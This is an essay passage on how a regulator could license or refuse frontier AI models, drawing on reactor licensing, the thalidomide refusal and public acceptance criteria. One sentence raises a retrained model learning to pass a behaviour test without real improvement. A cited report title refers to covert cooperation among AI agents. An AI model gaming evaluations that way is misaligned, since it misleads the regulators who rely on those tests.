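The NRC has never issued a final denial of a license for a finished power reactor, and an AI regulator would face some of the same pressures. The developer would have spent a great deal on training, and its customers and investors would be waiting. A utility with an idle reactor had to pay interest, but rivals were not about to make the reactor obsolete, as they could with an AI model. If new models keep arriving every ten weeks or so, a six-month delay could leave a model two versions behind before anyone outside the company had used it.

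A company can even defend competing at the frontier on safety grounds. In October 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic answered a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin of Encode, in an exchange reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei wrote that a company has much more power to raise the whole industry's standards if it is at the frontier. Calvin had complained, among other things, that Anthropic had dropped its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended that change as necessary for flexibility.

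An official who accepted Amodei's argument would find it hard to hold back a careful company while a less careful one moved ahead. But every applicant could describe itself as the careful one. Requiring a license of all developers would remove much of this difficulty within one country, since none could gain by skipping the review. It would do nothing about foreign competitors, and applicants would raise that competition at hearings.

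Refusing a model would still destroy much less value than refusing a reactor. Shoreham's owner had a plant that could only generate power, and only at that site. An AI developer can keep selling its previous model and use the same chips to train or run the next. It can also restrict the refused model to a few customers, remove its access to certain tools or put it aside. Amodei counted a delay to Mythos among the costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, and the company had no plans to release its internal Model 2. Developers can evidently afford to hold back some finished models, although so far they have chosen which ones themselves.

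Because these remedies are cheap, refusals would probably be rare, and as with reactors, that would not necessarily mean the regulator was weak. An inspector can examine a replaced weld, but a model retrained after failing a behavior test may learn to pass that test without improving elsewhere. The regulator should therefore judge the retrained model on new tests that the developer has not seen.

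Regulators have refused finished products before. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, rejected the American application for thalidomide before its link to birth defects was known. The FDA had much weaker legal powers then than it has today. A drug was easier to refuse than a reactor because the company could sell other products and nobody had to dismantle anything. An AI model would be easier to refuse than a reactor for some of the same reasons.

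Publishing the acceptance criteria before a developer finishes training would make a refusal easier to defend. The developer would know what it had to show, and the public could see whether officials had relaxed the criteria for an expensive model. The regulator could still keep the individual test questions secret so that nobody could train a model on them. By contrast, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House is not publicly releasing its framework for evaluating frontier models, so outsiders cannot check a model's results against it.
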